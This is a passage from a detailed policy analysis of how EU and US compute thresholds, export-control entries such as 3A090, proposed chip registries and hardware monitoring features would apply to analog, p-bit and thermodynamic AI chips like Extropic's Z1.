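New York's original RAISE Act referred to "computational operations", which would have suited p-bits better than the current wording. The 2026 amendment adopted California's approach, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that the final text has "integer or floating-point operations". The original version also applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so models trained on cheap new hardware might have fallen outside it anyway.

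Thermodynamic circuits that settle on an answer do not work in steps, so they have no operations to count. A regulator could instead count the operations a digital computer would need to get the same answer, but that count depends on the method the computer uses. Solving 1,000 linear equations by elimination, the textbook method, takes about 670 million operations. The conjugate gradient method would take about 22 million if the matrix had a condition number of 3 and an error of one in a million were acceptable. Operations would be easier to count on Normal Computing's CN101, because it updates 32-bit numbers in digital registers.

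### The Commission's two counting methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) describe two ways for developers to estimate training compute. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The architecture-based method calculates compute from the model's design. A developer multiplies the number of full training passes, each consisting of a forward and a backward pass, by the number of operations in each full pass. For large dense transformers, this is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

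The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × average utilisation

Training compute can be estimated by multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. For example, a model trained for 370,000 H100-hours, at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula applies to "GPUs or other hardware units", so it does not exclude unusual chips, but it requires a peak speed in FLOP/s for each chip.

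Developers can use either method, or another of their own, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. They must count all operations equally, whatever the floating-point precision.

### A transformer trained on analog chips

The architecture-based formula has no variable for the type of chip. The hundred-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP whether it was trained on GPUs or analog crossbars, so its developer would have to notify the Commission either way.

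The hardware-based method would give a much less reliable figure. Makers of analog chips quote speeds in low-precision operations, and it is unclear how many of those make one FLOP. The Peking University team needed 288 low-precision operations for three 12-bit multiplications by a small matrix. A regulator could rate such a chip by the 288 operations or by the three finished products, and the totals would differ about a hundredfold. Some analog training methods also collect updates in a second crossbar, extra work that a GPU would not do. For a mixture of chips, the Commission's formula averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type, so the analog chips still need a rating.

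A developer could avoid all this by choosing the architecture-based method. Losing the hardware-based method would matter more to an inspector, who can use it to check a developer's claim. With GPUs, the number of chips and how long they ran set an upper limit on the compute. For analog chips, an inspector would have no agreed limit to compare with the declared total.

The architecture-based method can also miss work when a developer changes the training algorithm. Anatrix and Normal Computing both want to use special hardware to solve the matrix equations in second-order training. Nobody has shown that this halves the number of tokens a large model needs, but if it did, the formula would give 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the model in the example, which is below the threshold, and would leave out the solver's work. The Commission says that developers should include any compute that contributes directly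 to changing a model's parameters, so the solver's work belongs in the total. But the developer would have to express in FLOP the work of a circuit that reaches its answer by settling into a stable state.

### Where both methods fail

The Commission's guidelines assume that essentially all general-purpose models are neural networks trained by forward and backward passes, which was accurate when it wrote them. The assumption also fits Extropic's Z1T. Extropic trained it as a neural network and reported its training compute in FLOP.

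An energy-based model trained by sampling has no forward and backward passes. Its training compute depends on how many rounds of Gibbs sampling each sample needs, and that number can rise during training as mixing slows. The compute therefore can't be calculated from the sizes of the model and the dataset alone.

One of the 70 × 70 grids in Extropic's image experiments shows how far off the usual estimate could be. With 4,900 p-bits and about 12 neighbours each, it has roughly 34,000 weights and biases. At 6 operations per parameter, one training example would take about 200,000 operations. But if each sample needs 250 rounds, as in the company's longest chain, the work is:

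250 × 4,900 × 12 ≈ 15 million coupling updates

If each update counts as two operations, like a multiply-accumulate, one sample takes about 29 million operations, over 140 times the usual estimate. If the network mixed ten times more slowly, the true figure would be ten times higher, but the usual estimate would not change.

The developer could count the rounds from its own training logs, a method the Commission would accept. It would still need a rate for converting coupling updates to FLOP, which nobody has set. The hardware-based method needs the same rate, because without it the chip has no peak speed in FLOP/s.

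### A billion p-bits and the European threshold

Extropic's planned cluster would have a billion p-bits on about 3,710 Z1 chips, each p-bit with 16 neighbours and 50 million updates a second. If each coupling update counts as two operations, the cluster's speed is:

10^9 × 16 × 50 million × 2 = 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate it would reach the European threshold in:

10^25 ÷ (1.6 × 10^18) = 6.25 million seconds ≈ 72 days

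By this count, the cluster would do as much work as about 5,400 H100s running at 30 per cent of their peak speed. Its Z1 chips would use about 6.4 megawatt-hours over the 72 days, while the H100s would need about 12,000 megawatt-hours to do 10^25 operations.

Other counting rules are just as defensible and give very different answers:

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^25 |
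|---|---|---|
| Each coupling update, counted as two | 1.6 × 10^18 | 72 days |
| Each coupling update, counted as one | 8 × 10^17 | 145 days |
| Each p-bit update, counted as one | 5 × 10^16 | 6.3 years |
| Only neural-network arithmetic, at 128 coupling updates per multiply-accumulate | 1.25 × 10^16 | 25 years |

The last row uses the conversion rate implied by Z1T. All the times would double if only half the p-bits updated on each clock tick. The longest time is 128 times the shortest, while the Commission allows an error of 30 per cent.

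Even an agreed count would be a poor guide to what the resulting model could do. According to Extropic, a Z1 has 215,904 coupling parameters, so the whole cluster would hold about 800 million at a time. A transformer with 800 million parameters would have to train on about two quadrillion tokens to use 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as many as the model in the earlier example. No developer would use that much compute on so small a model. The cluster would reach that total because sampling repeats the same simple additions many times.

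The scaling laws behind the thresholds describe neural networks, so they do not predict how good a model would be after 10^25 coupling updates.

Overcounting would do limited harm, partly because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. The cluster would pass 10^23 in about 17 hours by the most generous count, but a model that could only draw clothes would still not be general-purpose. If a weak general-purpose model crossed 10^25, its developer could argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but would bear the burden of proof. Undercounting is the more serious error, because a developer that reads the definition as excluding p-bits would report nothing.

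### What the NorthPole benchmark measured

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip, and its operations are easy to count. Kashif and colleagues, who take their main evidence from NorthPole, instead treat it as an event-driven chip whose work does not convert into FLOP. In the benchmark, it ran a three-billion-parameter transformer, using 4-bit integers for the weights and the signals between layers. Each card kept its data in 192 megabytes of SRAM, the digital memory used in ordinary processors.

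A transformer like this uses each parameter in one multiply-accumulate to produce a token:

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 operations per token

The 16-card system produced 28,356 tokens per second, so it did about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second, not counting the extra arithmetic in attention. An H100 running the same model would need the same number of operations per token.

Kashif and colleagues suggest, based on "synaptic events", that NorthPole needed about a hundred times fewer operations than the H100. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the model they describe. In the benchmark itself, NorthPole saved energy, producing about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as the H100. Part of that lead comes from the test conditions, since NorthPole handled 28 requests together and the H100 only one.

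The benchmark therefore does not show a capable model evading a compute threshold. It involved no training, and its computation consisted of integer operations, which the American laws name explicitly. Only the narrow reading of the EU definition would exclude them, and it would also exclude integer arithmetic on a GPU.

Chips that do compute with spikes would be a better test. Kashif and colleagues cite Intel's Loihi 2, which recognised a handwritten digit using about 0.0025 millijoules, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU. The result supports their point that FLOP describes such chips badly, but recognising digits is a very small task, and the figure is again for inference.

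### Why inference chips mostly leave the thresholds alone

Most of the unconventional chips on sale or in development are for inference, and the thresholds were not meant to limit how much a company runs a finished model. Serving a hundred times as many customers on analog chips would add nothing to a company's training total. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use, so one that crossed the threshold on GPUs is still covered by the law when it runs on analog chips. If its developer first retrained it to tolerate analog noise, that compute would count toward the total.

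Inference does count when it produces training data. The Commission includes the forward passes used to make synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even for samples that the developer throws away. Suppose a model with a hundred billion parameters generates ten trillion tokens of training text:

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fifth of the European threshold. If the developer kept only one token in ten and still wanted ten trillion, generating them alone would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold. Analog chips could do this work cheaply, and the architecture-based method would still count it if the developer recorded the tokens. California's law also counts reinforcement learning, where inference chips could generate the answers to be scored while GPUs updated the weights.

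The Commission excludes other kinds of inference from the European total, including safety tests and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. It also excludes compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. Running safety tests on cheap inference chips would therefore not bring a model closer to the threshold.

Chips that learn while in use would keep adding to a model's compute total. The Commission expects developers whose first estimate is below the threshold to monitor that total throughout the model's life, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the total reaches 10^25. Collecting the figures would be hard in practice, because they would come from many separate devices, each with its own slightly different copy of the model.

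### What the EU can do without a reliable count

*Article 51* of the AI Act covers general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, however few operations their training took. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test. According to *Recital 111*, compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability when the Act came into force, and benchmarks should supplement it.

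The European Commission can change the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, a form of EU law that does not require a full legislative process. It has said that it could also introduce additional thresholds. This power appears to cover the thresholds in Article 51 but not the definition of a floating-point operation in Article 3. The Commission could therefore probably add a separate test for p-bit hardware, but it might need new legislation to redefine a FLOP. It could also publish an exchange rate in its guidelines, which it can revise when technology makes that necessary.

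The Commission has so far been slow to use this power even for ordinary chips. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, but it put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

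*Article 52* also allows the Commission to designate an individual model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users, none of which depends on the chip. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

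The annex also allows the Commission to estimate training compute from the cost, duration or energy consumption of training. This avoids counting operations, but the estimate could be misleading for analog or p-bit chips. If they became good enough to train a frontier model, their main attraction would be low energy use, so regulators could infer little about the model's capabilities from a low electricity bill.

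These fallbacks would also tend to take effect later than the threshold. A developer can estimate FLOP before training starts, and the Commission expects notification as soon as the developer knows the model will cross the threshold. Regulators can get benchmark results only once a model works, and user numbers only after it is on the market. Without a usable FLOP count, the EU could still regulate a powerful model trained on p-bits, but it would lose much of its advance warning.

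California's definition of a frontier model, by contrast, depends on the number of operations and has no separate route for a model that is unusually capable. The state's technology department can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. When it does recommend one, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of p-bit updates would currently do badly on both criteria.

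The federal government has moved away from counting operations. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to identify frontier models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model trained on thermodynamic chips could qualify as a frontier model as easily as one trained on GPUs, but developers take part in the review voluntarily.

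## Do export rules and chip registries cover them?

Export controls also depend on counting operations, but they rate a chip's speed regardless of what model is later trained on it. The main US rule fits analog in-memory chips fairly well, although one word in it could exclude some of them. Whether it covers a p-bit chip depends on unsettled conventions, and the same chip can be covered under one convention and not under another. Most American proposals for tracking chips use this rule to define which chips they cover, so a chip that the rule misses would probably also go untracked.

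### How the US rule rates a chip

The rule is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's control list, which appears in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. It covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that exceed certain speed limits. The main measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

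The 2 reflects the convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two inputs to the multiplication. A chip therefore gets the same rating for 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers as for 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. An H100 can do about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits:

2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

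The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. It extends the rules to smaller chips with high computing power for their size, which buyers might otherwise combine in large numbers. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the processing) with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that factories generally use from the 16/14-nanometre generation onwards. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

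| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Exporters have to calculate TPP from the chip's highest theoretical speed. If the chip handles several bit lengths, they use the bit length that gives the highest TPP. If it processes both sparse matrices (those with many zeros) and dense ones, they use the dense speed. For example, Nvidia advertises twice the usual speed for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but exporters don't use the doubled figure.

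Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are also exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Many of the analog chips now in development are for laptops, cameras and similar devices, so they would be exempt unless they were very fast.

### Analog chips and the word "digital"

A note to 3A090 lists "in-memory processors" and "neural processors" among the circuits the entry includes. This supports covering analog chips, even though an analog crossbar is not a digital processing unit in any ordinary sense. But it doesn't settle the question, because some in-memory processors are entirely digital, and the note could refer only to those.

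Most commercial analog chips would probably be covered anyway, since they combine crossbars with digital processors. The entry requires only one digital unit, and the formula adds up the performance of all the processing units on the circuit, not just the digital ones. On a literal reading, a chip's analog arithmetic would therefore count toward the total if the chip also had even a small digital processor. A chip with crossbars but no digital processor, such as those in IBM's speech experiment, might fall outside the entry however fast it was. The drafters probably did not intend this difference.

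Bit length is another difficulty. Suppose a chip has 120 crossbars, each storing a 512 × 512 block of weights, and each completes a multiplication every 100 nanoseconds. It does about 315 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. If the inputs are 8-bit numbers and the devices store 4-bit weights, the longer input has 8 bits:

2 × 315 × 8 ≈ 5,000

The manufacturer might object that noise reduces the real precision to 4 bits, which would halve the rating to about 2,500. The regulations don't address this directly, but they do cover a similar case. Under entry 3A002, which covers equipment containing analog-to-digital converters, a converter's resolution is the number of bits it outputs, and a technical note excludes the effective number of bits. An official who applied the same approach to crossbars would use 8 bits.

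The instruction to use the highest TPP settles which operations to count, a question that remains open under the European training threshold. For the Peking University chips, counting the 288 low-precision operations at 3 bits would give a rating 24 times as high as counting the three finished 12-bit products (288 × 3 against 3 × 12). If the chips can do both, the higher rating applies.

The larger gap concerns chips made with older processes. The Peking University chips came from a 40-nanometre process, and *IMC-CLINIC* cited an efficient analog accelerator made at 28 nanometres. Chips of those generations normally have planar (flat) transistors, so none of their area counts towards performance density. The formula then divides by zero, and the most natural reading is that such a chip has no performance density and only the 4,800 limit applies to it.

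This hardly matters for digital chips, because an old process makes them slow and power-hungry, but an analog chip could avoid much of that penalty. A manufacturer could sell a planar chip with a TPP of 4,799 for use in data centres without triggering 3A090, and between three and four of them would match the TPP of an H100. In the earlier example, whether a planar chip was covered would depend on whether one counted 4 or 8 bits.

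Analog in-memory computing would also weaken a related control on high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that supplies a GPU with weights. Entry 3A090.c requires a licence to send this memory to China, but a chip that multiplies by its weights where they are stored needs much less of it. The chip from IBM and Micron uses flash memory, whereas the entry concerns dynamic random-access memory (DRAM).

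### Rating Extropic's Z1

Extropic's Z1 is harder to classify. Neither the company nor the Commerce Department appears to have published an export classification for it, so the ratings here are unofficial calculations from Extropic's specifications.

The rule defines a multiply-accumulate as D = A × B + C. In a p-bit's update, A could be a stored weight, B the state of a neighbour (+1 or −1) and C the running total, so the update nominally fits the formula. Extropic could argue that multiplying by −1 only changes a sign, and that the result is just the probability of a random flip. The rule also assumes that a chip's speed is the highest figure in its manual or brochure, but Extropic advertises a sampling rate and gives no figure for multiply-accumulates.

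If each coupling update does count as a multiply-accumulate, the Z1 performs about 216 trillion per second. A neighbour's state takes only one bit, so the precision of the weights sets the bit length:

at 4 bits: 2 × 216 × 4 ≈ 1,700

at 8 bits: 2 × 216 × 8 ≈ 3,450

Extropic's announcement gives neither the precision of the couplings nor the manufacturing process. The 4-bit weights in Z1T, the company's language model for the chip, suggest a precision of at least 4 bits. The Z1 measures less than 12 millimetres on each side, so its area is under 144 square millimetres. If it uses non-planar transistors, its performance density would be at least 12 at 4 bits and 24 at 8 bits, so 3A090.a would cover it either way. At 8 bits, its performance density would be higher than an H100's.

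With planar transistors, the Z1 would have to reach a TPP of 4,800, which would require couplings of at least 12 bits. If only half the p-bits update on each clock tick, every rating is halved. At Z1T's rate of 128 coupling updates per multiply-accumulate, the rating falls to nearly zero.

| What counts as a multiply-accumulate | Bit length | TPP | Minimum density if non-planar | Covered if non-planar? | Covered if planar? |
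|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coupling update | 8 | 3,450 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Every coupling update | 4 | 1,700 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Half as many updates | 8 | 1,700 | 12 | Yes | No |
| Half as many updates | 4 | 860 | 6 | No | No |
| Only neural-network arithmetic | 4 | 13 | 0.1 | No | No |

Even the number of couplings is uncertain. With 16 neighbours for each p-bit, the chip should have about 2.2 million couplings, but Extropic lists 215,904 coupling parameters, about a tenth as many, and does not explain the difference. Several couplings might share one parameter, which would leave the table's figures unchanged. But if the chip actually used only a tenth of the couplings, no row in the table would reach 1,600.

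Two of the rule's other provisions make little difference. The dense-matrix rule applies to chips that process both dense and sparse matrices, but the Z1's wiring is always sparse. The exemption for chips outside data centres would probably not help Extropic, because it plans to sell the Z1 on cards for servers. The company's two-chip stick is meant for edge devices, such as augmented-reality glasses, but about 1,900 sticks would hold as many p-bits as its planned cluster.

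Rating chips one at a time can miss equipment that combines many of them. A card with 16 Z1s would have a combined TPP of about 13,800 on the half-count at 4 bits, close to an H100's. But the entries for computers and boards depend on whether the equipment contains a chip that meets the limits in 3A090, and each Z1 would be well below them on that count. Even on the full 4-bit count, Extropic could get under the 1,600 limit by making a chip with four cores instead of eight.

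GPU makers have tried similar things. Nvidia redesigned its chips more than once to fit under earlier versions of the limits. Dividing a GPU into small pieces reduces its performance, however, because the pieces have to exchange large amounts of data quickly. The million-p-bit machine from Santa Barbara exchanged only single bits between its pieces and still worked well when they arrived late. If larger p-bit systems behave the same way, their makers could avoid a limit on individual chips more easily than GPU makers can.

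The Santa Barbara machine is easy to classify because it consists of FPGAs, which the note to 3A090 lists as "field-programmable logic devices". An official would rate each FPGA by its peak multiply-accumulate rate, whether or not the owner used it for p-bits.

### Circuits that settle on an answer

The formula works worst for thermodynamic circuits that settle into a solution, because they have no multiply-accumulate rate to enter. An exporter could give the speed of an equivalent digital computer, but the rule doesn't provide for equivalents. The result would also depend on the digital method used for comparison, as it would under a training threshold.

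Normal Computing's digital CN101 is easier to rate. It has four tiles of 64 variables each. If every variable affects every other in its tile, one complete update takes roughly 4 × 64 × 64, or about 16,000, multiply-accumulates. At 32 bits, the chip would need about 1.5 billion complete updates per second to reach a TPP of 1,600. It would probably have to finish an update on nearly every cycle of a fast clock, so it is almost certainly below the limit. That result is sensible, since nobody could train a large model on 256 variables.

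### Older entries for neural and optical computers

Entry 4A004 of the export control list has long covered neural computers and optical computers, with no minimum speed. Kashif and colleagues worried that export controls based on compute thresholds would miss neuromorphic chips entirely, but they overlooked this much older entry. It comes from a list maintained by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, so European countries have the same entry. American exporters need a licence to send neural or optical computers to China and to most other countries that aren't close US allies.

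The definition of a neural computer covers only hardware that imitates neurons and can change the strength and number of its own connections in response to earlier data. That fits neuromorphic chips that keep learning while in use, the kind Kashif and colleagues considered hardest to regulate. An analog chip that runs a finished model without changing it would not qualify, but one that updated its own weights during training would be a stronger candidate.

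A lawyer could argue either way about whether export rules cover the Z1. Its p-bits resemble simple neurons and its weights are adjustable, but if a separate processor works out the adjustments, the chip is not modifying itself.

The same entry covers optical computers only if they represent data with light and their logic elements are built from directly coupled optical devices. Microsoft's analog machine multiplies with light but passes the results through electronics on every cycle, so its optical parts are not directly coupled. Lumai's server combines an optical unit with digital processors, so it might fall outside the entry for a similar reason, but the company has not published enough about the design to tell.

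Another entry, 3A001, includes "neural network integrated circuits", also regardless of speed. Read broadly, the phrase would cover every chip in this field and most modern phones. The government evidently reads it more narrowly, since otherwise it would have had little need to write 3A090 for AI chips in 2022. But officials could still rely on the phrase to control an unusual chip that the TPP formula handles badly.

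### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The published text of 3A090 is misleading about where exporters need a licence. It requires one for 3A090.a chips going to "any destination worldwide". This requirement comes from the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to control the spread of advanced chips to nearly every country. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, but the requirement remains in the code, along with several licence exceptions created for it. In practice, controls still focus on China and other countries that the US government regards as security risks.

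The policy on China has also loosened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Before then, its default was to refuse them. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so a Z1 would rate far below it by any of the counts above. If 3A090 covered a p-bit chip, the government could therefore examine sales to China but would not necessarily block them.

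Congress is now close to tightening the rules again. Three bills were expected to go into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 5 December, the bills were not yet law and negotiators had not released the final text.

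The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. A second bill, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines, so it would apply equally regardless of the kind of chip a factory made. A third, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track advanced chips after export.

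All of these measures work by restricting what China can buy, so they have less effect on a technology that Chinese companies can develop themselves. Two of the most advanced analog projects, the Peking University solver and Anatrix's AX100, are Chinese.

### Registries and the Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to an American chip registry is a provision in the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, the act's sponsor in the House, offered a version of it as an amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would allow the Commerce Department to keep a record of covered chips sent abroad, including where each one is and who is using it. The department could require designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Within a year of enactment, it would also have to require a check,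 such as an inspection or a location signal, that exported chips have not gone to a prohibited country.

This would be a partial registry at most, because the requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States and keeping the record would be optional. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, argues that keeping the record should be compulsory because governments might later need such records to verify a treaty on AI.

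The Chip Security Act has taken its scope from the control list since it was introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025. Both that version and the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) covered chips classified under 3A090 or a related entry, 3A001.z, and computers classified under 4A090 or 4A003.z. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, an announcement from Bill Huizenga's office.

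Relying on existing entries saves Congress from writing its own technical definition, but it also means that a chip's classification affects both the export controls on computers containing it and any requirement to track them. Under the eCFR, a chip exempted from 3A090 cannot bring a computer under 4A090 or the ".z" entries. Suppose the Commerce Department accepted that only half of a Z1's p-bits update at once and that its couplings have 4 bits. The chip would fall outside 3A090, a server containing it would normally fall outside 4A090, and a law that relied on those entries alone would not require anyone to track either.

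The June 2026 text might still cover these chips because, besides the listed entries, it includes "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The U.S. Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text* has similar wording. This wording could cover an analog accelerator that has no digital processing unit but runs the same language models as a controlled GPU. It applies less clearly to p-bit chips, which run different algorithms and work differently inside. A Z1 that generated text through Z1T might be functionally equivalent to a GPU, but its manufacturer could point out that it still needed an FPGA or another digital chip to complete the task.

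It is also unclear how fast a chip must be to count as equivalent. An analog chip may perform the same function as an H100 but be too slow to replace it. If officials used TPP to set the threshold, they would again have to decide how to calculate it for analog chips.

The June text also excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The similar exemption in 3A090 has a limit of 4,800, but this one has no such limit. The text requires the Commerce Department to revise the definition regularly, but only to keep the requirements confined to data-centre products. A company could therefore sell fast analog chips for workstations without having to track them. For GPUs, the distinction between data-centre and other products partly reflects large differences in power use and cooling. A Z1 draws less than a watt whether it is in a server or a pair of glasses, so the distinction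 would depend mostly on how Extropic marketed it.

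## Can monitoring features be built into them?

A law that requires companies to track a chip works best if the hardware can report where it is and what it has done. Engineers have proposed several such features for GPUs, and most need only a small digital circuit. Every analog, p-bit and thermodynamic system described so far relies on some digital electronics, but these often sit on a separate chip, which the owner could replace. One of the main ways to check what a chip has computed is to repeat the calculation on a second machine, and physical noise undermines this method.

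### What each feature needs

The table uses Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Near-term" means a feature needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "needs R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Feature | Purpose | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique identity | Ties a chip to its entry in a registry | A secret key or a physical fingerprint | Near-term |
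| Signed firmware | Keeps altered control software from running | A processor and a key that the owner can't change | Exists on the H100 |
| Location check | Limits how far the chip can be from a known server | A key and a network link | Near-term in software |
| Usage meter | Counts the work done | A counter that the owner can't reset | Needs R&D |
| Expiring licence | Slows or stops the chip | A key, a clock or counter, and a way to block work | Needs R&D |
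| Attestation | Gives signed evidence of what the chip loaded or ran | A key, signed firmware and protected memory | Needs R&D for regulatory use |

A chip can prove its identity by signing a random number with a secret key that the factory permanently wrote into it. A physical unclonable function instead uses small manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, though Ansari notes that its security needs more research. Analog and p-bit hardware has plenty of such differences. At the factory, Extropic measures how the random circuits on its X0 chip respond to their control voltages, and those measurements could also serve as a fingerprint if they vary enough between chips. Analog memory cells would be less suitable, because their conductance drifts over time and changes whenever someone loads new weights.

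When an H100 starts up, it checks a digital signature on its firmware, the control software closest to the hardware. A crossbar or a grid of p-bits runs no software, so this check belongs in the digital processor that loads the weights and supplies the inputs. If that processor is an FPGA, the manufacturer would also have to sign the file that configures it.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check doesn't depend on how the chip does its arithmetic. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, found that software alone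 could do the check fairly cheaply. Ansari gives the estimated cost as under $1 million over several years, for several dozen servers. *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost", recommends physical inspections to follow up leads, and argues that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

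Some unconventional chips would be easier to meter than a GPU, provided the meter could count in the chip's own units. The p-bits on a Z1 follow a 50-megahertz clock, so counting clock ticks would show how much sampling the chip had done. A counter in an analog chip could add 262,144 multiply-accumulates whenever a 512 × 512 crossbar produced an output. A meter on a circuit that settles on an answer could record the number and length of its runs. There would still be no rate for converting clock ticks or settling times into FLOP.

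Protecting the counter would take little space. One design that Ansari describes spreads 10,000 security blocks, each of up to 40,000 transistors, across a chip. Together, the blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, and a small chip could use fewer blocks. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the block stops part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. In another scheme, a GPU whose licence had expired would fall to 1 per cent of normal performance. A similar circuit could stop a Z1's sampling clock or disconnect an analog chip's converters.

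Attestation is easiest for a chip's settings. The H100 can sign a report on its firmware, but when Ansari wrote, the protected mode that such reports rely on did not work across several GPUs, and frontier training would need it to. Evidence of what a chip ran is harder to produce. The controller of a p-bit chip could sign a record of the couplings it had loaded. (Extropic's Z1T post says a Z1 has 2,135,904 of these, so the lower figure of 215,904 is probably a misprint.) For an analog chip, a record of the intended weights would only approximately match the stored weights.

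### When the controller is a separate chip

In Extropic's desktop kit, the X0 chips sit on small boards that plug into a motherboard beside the processor and FPGA. The first Z1 systems will also have FPGAs on the same board as the Z1 chips, to write data to them and read the results. A processor or FPGA placed there could hold a key, reply to location checks, count the work it passed on and stop when a licence expired. The p-bit chip would then need no monitoring features of its own, as long as it couldn't work without the processor or FPGA. If a GPU did this job instead, the system would have whatever monitoring features the GPU had.

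This arrangement is weaker than building the features into the chip, because the features identify and restrict only the controller. A company that bought Z1 cards for a data centre in Singapore could leave the controllers there, ship the Z1 chips to China and fit them to new controllers. The location check would still place the hardware in Singapore, and the meter would record no use.

According to Ansari's analysis of attackers, even a state could not practically alter the circuits inside thousands of chips, because the work takes a specialised laboratory and must be repeated on every chip. But an engineer has to design a replacement controller only once, and a factory can then make as many copies as the owner needs.

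The factory measurements would make things somewhat harder for smugglers. Extropic's kit stores them so that users can set a circuit's probability without knowing which voltage to apply, and a replacement controller would need the same data. A manufacturer could encrypt the measurements so that only the original controller could read them. An owner could still measure the circuits again, though this would be laborious.

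Putting a small digital circuit on the same piece of silicon as the p-bits or crossbars would be safer. The circuit would block data from any controller it did not recognise, much as some printers reject other companies' ink cartridges. Extropic makes its p-bits from ordinary transistors, and analog chips already contain conventional circuits around their crossbars, so manufacturers could add this one. Extropic has also raised the possibility of combining a GPU and p-bits on one chip. Normal Computing's CN101 is already digital and could contain the monitoring features itself.

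A meter is harder to protect in an optical machine, because an owner could take the lights, panels and sensors apart and reassemble them around other electronics. It would be harder still to protect in the million-p-bit machine from Santa Barbara, because the owner could remove it by loading a design without a meter onto the FPGAs.

### The flexHEG design

The most ambitious proposal for GPUs also puts the monitoring circuit beside the accelerator. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, describes a secure processor that every instruction must pass through to reach the accelerator. The processor checks each program against a set of rules, which several governments could update by jointly signing new firmware. The rules might cap the total FLOP of a training run, limit the size of its dataset or require a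 current licence.

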